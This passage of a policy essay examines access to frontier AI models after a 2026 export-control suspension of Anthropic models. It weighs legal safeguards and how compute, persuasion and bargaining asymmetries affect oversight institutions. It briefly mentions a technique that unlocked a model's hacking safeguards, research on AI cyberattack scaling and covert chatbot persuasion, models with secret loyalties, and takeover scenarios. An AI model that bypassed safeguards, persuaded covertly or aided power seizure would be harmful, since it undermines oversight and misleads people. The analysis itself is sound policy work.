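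The June shutdown was indiscriminate, which gave critics some accidental protection. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, so a government that could restrict it only by shutting it down for everyone would suffer serious political damage. Better identity checks would remove much of that protection. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and whether those users can reach a restricted model indirectly. If developers did the same for all their customers, they could keep Americans online during the next directive, but they could also cut off a single newspaper without anybody else noticing.

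### Whether export law covers using a model

Export controls normally restrict shipping goods or transferring technology. They can apply inside the United States, because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. The June directive extended this idea to people who only send questions to a model and read its answers.

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

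Mayer Brown sees several problems with this. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely isn't an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and this suggests that the department didn't already have it. And the letter covered every foreign national, although the regulation is tied to particular countries.

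One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. But the courts are a poor remedy for a short shutdown. The government withdrew the controls after 18 days, and a full case about the limits of export law could easily take longer.

The legal question matters well beyond Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the directive worried developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene. If the department's reading of the law is right, an official can restrict access to a frontier model by letter, without a vote in Congress or a hearing. Export law wouldn't directly bar a newspaper staffed entirely by American citizens, but one with a Canadian reporter would need to deny that reporter access to the model or apply for a licence.

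### The government's security case

Officials had reason to worry in June. Only safeguards kept Fable users from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities, and if Amazon's technique had unlocked them all, any paying customer could have used them. An official who learns of such a technique can't wait weeks for a full investigation. Even Mayer Brown, which doubts the directive's legal basis, accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave the government a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence.

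A government may also have intelligence it can't put in a letter, such as evidence that a foreign service is already using a technique. It would be strange to leave the decision entirely to the company selling the model, which loses money whenever it withdraws one. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

There is also a security case for the government's part in choosing trusted partners. Officials may know more than a developer about which water system or hospital network an attacker would target. Project Glasswing's first named partners were mostly large technology companies, while the order mentions small institutions that a developer could easily overlook.

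The evidence behind the June directive looks weak in retrospect. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, called Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the update. Anthropic is defending its own product, but the government's decision to restore access is consistent with its claims.

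Officials couldn't have known all this on the first evening, so a suspension of a few days was defensible. The lack of written reasons and the inclusion of every foreign national are much harder to justify. Anthropic wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Such a process could still let officials act within an hour if it required them to explain their decision soon afterwards.

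### The September accord and the Pentagon's designation

The administration's next big statements on AI did little to settle who gets access. On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order gave no institution a right to use a model.

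The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can sue over it. Outside evaluators could help a legislature if they told it which models a company was using internally and who else had them. But the accord formalises self-regulation, and its vague mention of future "laws or regulations" leaves later governments to make any of this mandatory.

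The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic bears more directly on access. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). A federal court in California had earlier ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

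After seeing Anthropic lose government business over its conditions, other developers may hesitate to displease the administration, for example by offering an opposition party a model that officials would prefer to keep to themselves. The appeals court's majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court or a parliament could say the same about any model it rents. If the Pentagon, with its budget and technical staff, worries that a supplier might change a model it relies on, a parliamentary office has at least as much reason to worry.

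### Governments that depend on American models

Allied governments were more vulnerable than American institutions to losing access in June. The directive was aimed at foreigners, and Axios reports that the loss of the models stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Anthropic had just announced Project Glasswing's expansion abroad. Mythos 5 became available again to a set of US organisations on 26 June, but four days later Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the government.

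American policy meanwhile encourages allies to depend on American AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes a programme to sell them complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications, which must comply with export controls. An ally that bought a package would get useful technology, but a single change in those controls could affect everything from its data centres to the software in its schools.

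A foreign opposition party is in an even weaker position, because it needs its own government to tolerate its use of a model and the American government to allow the export. The two governments might cooperate, since a foreign leader could ask Washington to put some organisations on an approved list and leave others off. English judges, who use Microsoft's Copilot, also depend on an American company, although the June directive didn't affect them.

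Allies have some bargaining power. Leicht proposes that they offer cheap energy for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, which would make a cut-off expensive for the companies. But a company can't promise to disobey its own government, so the contract would need a matching commitment from Washington. Conner asks whether American developers are free to share frontier AI abroad. If they aren't, some allies may already be negotiating for access that the developers can't offer.

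### What would make access harder to withdraw

The events of June 2026 are a useful test of proposals to make access more durable, because most of these proposals would have helped with part of the problem.

| Safeguard | How it would have helped in June 2026 | How an institution could still lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | It could have required written reasons and an early hearing | The legislature repeals it, or the executive ignores it |
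| Contracts with several suppliers | Users could have switched to another developer's model | The government restricts all the suppliers at once |
| Locally held copy | The copy would have kept running | A law forbids its use, or better models make it obsolete |
| Public computing capacity | It could have run the local copy | Whoever controls the budget or the building closes it |

A statute could give institutions an enforceable right of access, which the June order expressly withholds. It could give both chambers of Congress, the courts and recognised opposition parties access on the same day as the executive's political leadership. It would work better if these institutions applied to an office the legislature controls, or directly to the developer, so that no minister approved the list.

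The statute would also need an emergency exception, since some models will turn out to be dangerous. Officials could suspend access immediately, but would have to give written reasons within, say, two days. A judge could see any classified evidence in private, and the suspension would lapse after 14 days unless the judge extended it. Under that rule, the June directive would have expired on the 26th unless a judge had extended it. If the courts used the model themselves, judges would be ruling on their own access, so a panel that didn't use it could hear those cases.

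Legislation can also reduce access. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the department's claim to control who uses a model from abroad. A governing party with a solid majority could also repeal an access guarantee before it moved against the courts. Unless the guarantee is in the constitution, it therefore protects better against an impulsive official than against a party that controls both the executive and the legislature.

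Contracts with several suppliers are the quickest improvement. Throughout June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, and the directive didn't cover other developers. An institution with a second contract would have lost some capability but could have kept working. The suppliers have to be different developers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resold access to Fable through their clouds, and a customer who used all three would still have lost it.

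Switching also takes preparation. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company may have built a model into internal tools and customer services, and may need to check its data rules and test the replacement. A court could do that work in advance and run the second model on a few real tasks each month, so that it finds problems before a crisis.

A second American supplier protects users well against a dispute between the government and one company, but offers little protection against a policy that covers the whole industry, because all American developers answer to the same government. On the day that Mythos partly returned, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step towards broader availability. The next day, Axios mentioned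 that OpenAI's model had been through government reviews that the company considered unsustainable.

A foreign supplier would escape such a policy, but the institution would then depend on another government. An institution can avoid both problems by holding its own copy of a model. If the model has open weights, the institution needs nobody's permission to keep running its copy, although a future law might forbid it. A developer could also license a closed model to run on a parliament's own servers, under a contract that let the parliament keep using it during a dispute. Technicians would have to confirm that the copy could work without contacting the developer, who could otherwise switch it off remotely.

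Local copies of closed models raise a security problem, because a spy could steal the weights from a parliament's server and no one could get them back. A version trained without dangerous biological knowledge would be safer and would still do the legal work. If the parliament were foreign, Washington could also block the delivery of a copy more easily than the rental of a service. The department has traditionally controlled transfers of technology, so its authority over model weights is firmer than its claim over remote use.

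The copy also needs hardware to run on. Parliaments and courts could share a public data centre, which would cost less than building one for each, but who governs it would matter as much as the hardware. If the interior ministry ran it, the government could shut it down during a constitutional crisis and claim that it needed urgent maintenance. A board appointed by several institutions would be harder to capture, and a budget set years in advance would make it harder for a government to withhold funding. Each institution should also have a reserved share of the computing power, so that the executive couldn't crowd out the others when demand was high.

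A legislature could sensibly combine these by using the best closed model for most work, keeping a tested contract with a second developer, and running an open model on computers it controls. An institution with that arrangement could have got through the nineteen days in June with some inconvenience. A two-year suspension would be harder to withstand, because the open model would fall further behind unless its developers kept publishing new ones, and the executive would have the latest models throughout.

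## Whether access would restrain the powerful

Advocates of access expect a parliamentary committee to become an effective check on the ministry it oversees if it has the same frontier model, a second supplier and its own servers. That is plausible for work that only requires a good enough model, but much less so where the committee has to outperform the ministry, which can usually afford to run far more copies.

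### A hundred agents against a hundred thousand

Suppose the committee can run 100 AI agents at once and the ministry 100,000, and each agent reads 1,000 pages an hour. If the committee obtains a 10-million-page record of the ministry's contracts, its agents would need 100 hours, or just over four days, to read it. The ministry's agents would need six minutes.

The committee can take four days to read the documents in an inquiry that lasts six months. The ministry's faster reading doesn't change whether a payment went to a company owned by the minister's cousin. Both sides would pay about $5,000, at 500 tokens a page and $1 per million tokens, because they process the same pages.

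The committee might need to read only a sample. If 1 percent of the ministry's payments are improper, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one improper payment (1 − 0.99^300).

Legal challenges are similar when the law is fairly clear, because the government's extra AI agents can't make a plainly unlawful decree lawful. In a close case, though, they might help the government win by producing a better argument.

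The committee could not read documents as fast as the ministry could produce them, however. If each of the ministry's agents could write 100 pages an hour, together they could produce another 10 million pages every hour, and the committee would need four days to read each hour's output. A minister could obstruct the inquiry by handing over too many documents. A government could also replace each decree that a court struck down with a slightly different one. Better procedures would help more than a better model. A court can suspend a decree while it considers the case, and a committee can insist on original records with an index.

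### How much extra compute is worth

Some contests have a winner, and the side with more inference compute can make more attempts. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove a result that applies when both sides use the same model, make independent attempts at the same problem and submit their best one. If the ministry makes *n* attempts and the committee makes *m*, the ministry's chance of having the better entry is

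n / (n + m)

This is because every attempt is equally likely to be the best overall. With 100,000 attempts against 100, the ministry wins 99.9 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues express the result in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, where every tenfold difference in attempts is worth 400 points.

The committee's position may be less hopeless than this suggests, because the formula covers only how often the ministry wins, not by how much. The ministry's best entry might be barely better than the committee's, which matters in an auction but may not matter to a judge. The ministry also has to identify its best attempt. Liu and colleagues used tasks that could be scored automatically, for example by how fast a program ran. Nobody has an equally reliable way to pick the best of 100,000 legal briefs.

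Agents also gain less from additional tokens late in a very long run. Liu and colleagues gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems. The agents kept improving, but at the largest budgets they gained less from continuing than they would have from fresh attempts. A ministry could respond by starting many short sessions, so the slowdown wouldn't remove its advantage.

Getting agents to work together is harder. *PACE* (2026) reviews several studies in which adding agents brought diminishing returns. In one, by Kim and colleagues, adding agents made results worse once the underlying model scored above about 45 percent on its own. A ministry can easily split 10 million pages among its agents, but it may gain little from asking 100,000 of them to agree on a political strategy.

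AISI's *More compute, more capability* supports the distinction between these kinds of work. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent, but on a health benchmark every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing a cyberattack. A constitutional argument can't be checked this way until a court rules on it.

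Unequal compute should therefore worry the committee most in cyber conflict. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attacked simulated networks. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the person running the attack. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. If that continued, a thousandfold advantage would bring three such gains. The committee's only consolation is that it also benefits when software companies fix flaws.

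Some researchers expect the advantage of large budgets to fade. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that increases its training budget about 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. Better chips and algorithms help both. The gap between their models grows at first, then shrinks because each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the last. On the paper's default figures, the gap peaks after a little over three years.

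However, they measure how well a model predicts human text, and they concede that contests could be different. In a contest, a slightly better model could still win every time. Their analysis is encouraging for audits and legal research, but much less so for a committee facing a hostile intelligence service.

### Persuading voters

Politics is partly a contest for votes, so a small advantage in persuasion could decide an election. A party without AI is likely to be at a disadvantage. In the experiments described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than people with proven persuasive skill or long professional experience, even though those people had strong incentives to win.

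When both parties have AI, how they train and instruct their models may matter more than who has the better model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The researchers expect these methods to matter more than larger models. A government that can retrain its model could therefore out-persuade an opposition party that can only send it questions. Since these methods also tend to reduce accuracy, a party that refused to mislead voters might be less persuasive.

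Laboratory results on AI persuasion probably exaggerate what either side could achieve. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,160 recruits used a chatbot platform built for the study. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly promoting a universal basic income to some of them, and their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much, but people rarely start such conversations on their own. The small effect is more reassuring because the researchers chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, though it could still decide a very close election.

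The opposition can also help without winning the argument, because the people judging it hear a second side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI models judged claims about Covid and the climate. The judges' accuracy fell sharply when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer. They were harder to mislead when two debaters argued opposite sides, especially the weaker judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate likewise helped most when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. On programming problems, its advantage over a single adviser fell from 0.140 to 0.033 on an accuracy score when the judge was a stronger model. If human judges and voters respond as these AI judges did, they would benefit most from the opposition having a good model when they have little AI of their own.

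### Bargaining with a weaker agent

Committees and ministries also bargain over things such as budgets and which documents the ministry will release. In the most realistic experiment with unequal agents, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got $100 and told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded the employees' real belongings, including snowboards and ping-pong balls, without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

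People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a fair deal, people rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A committee might similarly be satisfied with a settlement that a better agent would have improved, which is another reason to publish which models each institution uses.

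Older models produced a similar pattern. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and property. The side with the weaker model generally got a worse deal, but the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was always the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was always the seller.

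A stronger model isn't always a better negotiator, though. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Within one company's range, the stronger model got the larger share. That pattern was unreliable across companies, and Alibaba's flagship kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to the other companies' flagships. Capability did protect users from the worst deals. The weakest group of models accepted deals that lost money for one side 19.2 percent of the time, and the flagships almost never did.

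These experiments suggest that a committee needs a good model more urgently than the best one. They vary the quality of the agents, not their number, so they don't test the example of 100 agents against 100,000. Political bargaining also differs from selling a bicycle because in politics people approve the final terms and the same parties meet again the next year.

### Equal models and unequal users

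One institution may use the same model and compute better than another. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inequalities in the availability, quality and quantity of agents, and points out that people with identical agents may still get different results because their skills and equipment differ.

Skilled users don't always gain more from AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI improved both groups' scores and cut the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139. This is encouraging for a small party whose staff have little training in law or finance.

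Among participants who had used the assistant, the gap partly returned in a follow-up exercise without AI, with the more educated ahead by 0.200. An institution that loses access during a dispute would therefore still need people who understand the work. Cruces and colleagues also describe earlier studies, which had mixed results.

| Setting | Who benefited most from AI |
|---|---|
| 5,172 customer-support agents | Novices and less skilled agents |
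| 758 management consultants | Weaker performers |
| Three field experiments with 4,867 software developers | Less experienced developers |
| More than 160,000 software developers | Experienced developers |
| Entrepreneurs in Kenya | Strong performers, while weak performers lost out |
| A university debating competition | More able debaters |

*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. AI tends to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger users when it supplies expertise the weaker ones lack or does the task reliably, but it tends to widen the gap when users have to decide which advice to follow, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs did. Much oversight work requires such decisions. For example, a new member of parliament who asks how to respond to a constitutional crisis will get several reasonable suggestions and must choose among them. For more routine work, such as checking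 invoices, experts could build a tool once and every committee could use it.

Researchers disagree about how much instructions matter when agents bargain. In Project Deal, telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' asking prices. But in Liang and Xu's experiments, differences in how patient agents were told to be explained 90 percent of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which covers about 120,000 negotiations between agents using instructions from competing participants, found that warmth and planning still mattered. Project Deal's instructions came from interviews of less than ten minutes, which might explain why its result was different.

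In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained for them. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person, and depended heavily on who had written the instructions. The paper calls the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". A guarantee of equal access that paid for licences but not for training users would probably favour whichever institution already had more of this skill.

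### Auditors already using AI

GAO, Congress's auditor, already uses AI to sort large numbers of public comments by theme, turn documents such as PDFs into tables that analysts can search, and find laws that require it to do an audit. Its chief data officer, Lindsey Saul, says in Federal News Network's *GAO leans into AI as research tool* that AI helps the agency keep up with Congress's growing requests.

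These tasks require only a certain level of capability, so GAO doesn't need to read faster than the departments it audits. But Saul's statement is about workload, and auditors can get through more documents without uncovering more wrongdoing. A better test would be to hide known irregularities in old contracts and compare how many of them auditors find with and without AI. The test should also count false alarms, because people have to investigate them. If 100 agents together flag 5,000 suspicious payments and each payment takes an investigator two hours to check, checking them all takes 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person.

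Government departments also benefit from AI. The Pentagon has begun using it to draft some of its required reports to Congress, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (2026).

### Secrets, subpoenas and soldiers

The committee's model can analyse only the records it has. If the ministry classifies a contract or never writes down an order, the committee could still miss it, however many agents it runs. Random sampling also fails if the ministry leaves the worst payments off the list.

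Information may help the weaker side more than extra capability would. In *RevengeBench* (2026), AI agents played games against opponents, sometimes with access to the opponent's strategy. Models that did badly without this access gained the most from it, while stronger models could often work out a winning strategy by playing. Games are a loose analogy for politics, but a whistleblower's memo could easily help a committee more than another thousand AI agents, in which case legal protection for the whistleblower would matter more than a larger compute budget.

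Holding officials to account also requires the power to compel answers. A model can draft a good subpoena, but a committee needs the legal authority to issue it and a court willing to enforce it. A newspaper has no such authority, and a small one might drop an accurate story because it couldn't afford lawyers if a minister sued.

In an extreme case, the government ignores the court, and the outcome depends on people with weapons. Forethought cites South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders, and thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. Access to AI might have helped a court declare the orders unlawful more quickly, but it can't make soldiers obey the court.

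### Making abuse more difficult

Access can still be useful despite these limits, because institutions can restrain a leader without being able to defeat one. Forethought argues that takeovers typically require secrecy, since too many people would object if they knew about the plan. Better tools for watching the government make such plans harder to hide.

The number of watchers matters as well as their strength. If 50 newspapers, auditors and opposition offices each have an independent 5 percent chance of noticing an abuse, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. One success may be enough to expose corruption, so broad access is useful there for the same reason that it is dangerous for biological weapons.

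The assumption that the 50 watchers would detect abuse independently is a strong one. If they all use the same model and it overlooks a trick, they may all miss the abuse. They may also all lack the same secret document. Giving them models from several developers would help with the first problem, as would employing people who distrust a model's first answer.

Greater scrutiny could also change how officials behave before anyone catches them. An official who expects software to check every contract has a good reason not to sign a corrupt one. A more determined official might move the discussion to private phones and keep fewer records. That would still hamper a large conspiracy, which is difficult to run without writing anything down, at least while it depends on human staff.

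This is the best argument for access, but it applies mainly to slow abuses. A court can act on evidence of a plan to postpone next year's election, but may have no time to respond to a coup that succeeds overnight. Similarly, Forethought thinks tools that help citizens coordinate could matter a lot while a leader gradually weakens checks and balances, but wouldn't stop a sudden takeover with advanced military technology.

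### Helping the government more than its critics

A sceptic could object that broad access would strengthen incumbents most. A ministry already has more money, staff and data than its critics, and AI makes all of these more useful. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-funded groups could use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations or produce personalised propaganda at scale. A citizens' group could use agents to write policy proposals and run campaigns, but it would have far fewer agents.

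AI could also help governments by removing much of the difficulty of running a large bureaucracy. Forethought points out that this difficulty has historically limited what leaders can do. Orders get lost, departments disagree, and officials delay instructions they dislike. Opposition parties wouldn't get the same benefit because they don't run bureaucracies of that size.

This objection is strong against the claim that equal access would produce equal power, but weaker as a reason to deny critics access. In the earlier example, taking away the committee's 100 agents would still leave the ministry with 100,000.

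The objection is stronger when a policy would give an incumbent something new. If a developer published the weights of its best model, dissidents could use it to defend themselves, but a foreign autocrat who previously couldn't buy it could use it for surveillance, and would probably have more computers to run it on. Giving access to selected institutions avoids some of this problem.

### One AI project or several

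Another way to prevent exclusive access is to make sure that more than one organisation builds frontier AI. Some proposals would instead merge Western work on AGI into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Competing developers have a reason to sell better products sooner and more cheaply, so outsiders get access without anyone having to guarantee it. They also have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct, including secret loyalties in a model. A single project would face neither pressure. It would probably also be closer to the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

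Supporters of a single project have serious arguments. If building AGI could go catastrophically wrong, each extra developer might add another chance of disaster. Rivals may also neglect safety to stay ahead. One project could have more money for security and fewer systems for foreign spies to attack. Forethought accepts that merging would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but it thinks regulation could achieve some of the same reduction and that China might respond to a merger by speeding up. It is also unsure whether merging would improve security, since a single project would be harder to steal from but a more attractive target.

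*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership led by the United States and shared with its allies and companies. Belfield argues that it could be more legitimate and secure than a project run by one state or by large technology companies, and that frontier training will soon cost too much for nearly anyone else. Allies would have a stake in the partnership, and a stake is stronger than a customer's permission to use a model. But, as with Leicht's energy deals, governments would hold the stake rather than their domestic critics.

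A single project could be designed to share access. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, while rules restrict the project's own lobbying and its links to the government. The same rules could guarantee access for courts and legislatures. Forethought mainly worries that these protections would depend on policy, whereas competing companies share their products because they need customers. A project powerful enough could ignore its own rules. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a more extreme scenario, in which AI progress accelerates so much that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. No national law would then reliably give anyone access to its models.

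Having several projects doesn't guarantee broad access either. If each company earned more by using its best model internally than by selling it, as Patel fears, five companies could keep their best models to themselves. They would check one another to some extent, but a court or newspaper would still be using a weaker model. Several developers and a legal right of access would work better together. The developers' rivalry would make the right harder to take away, and the right would cover institutions they had no commercial reason to serve.
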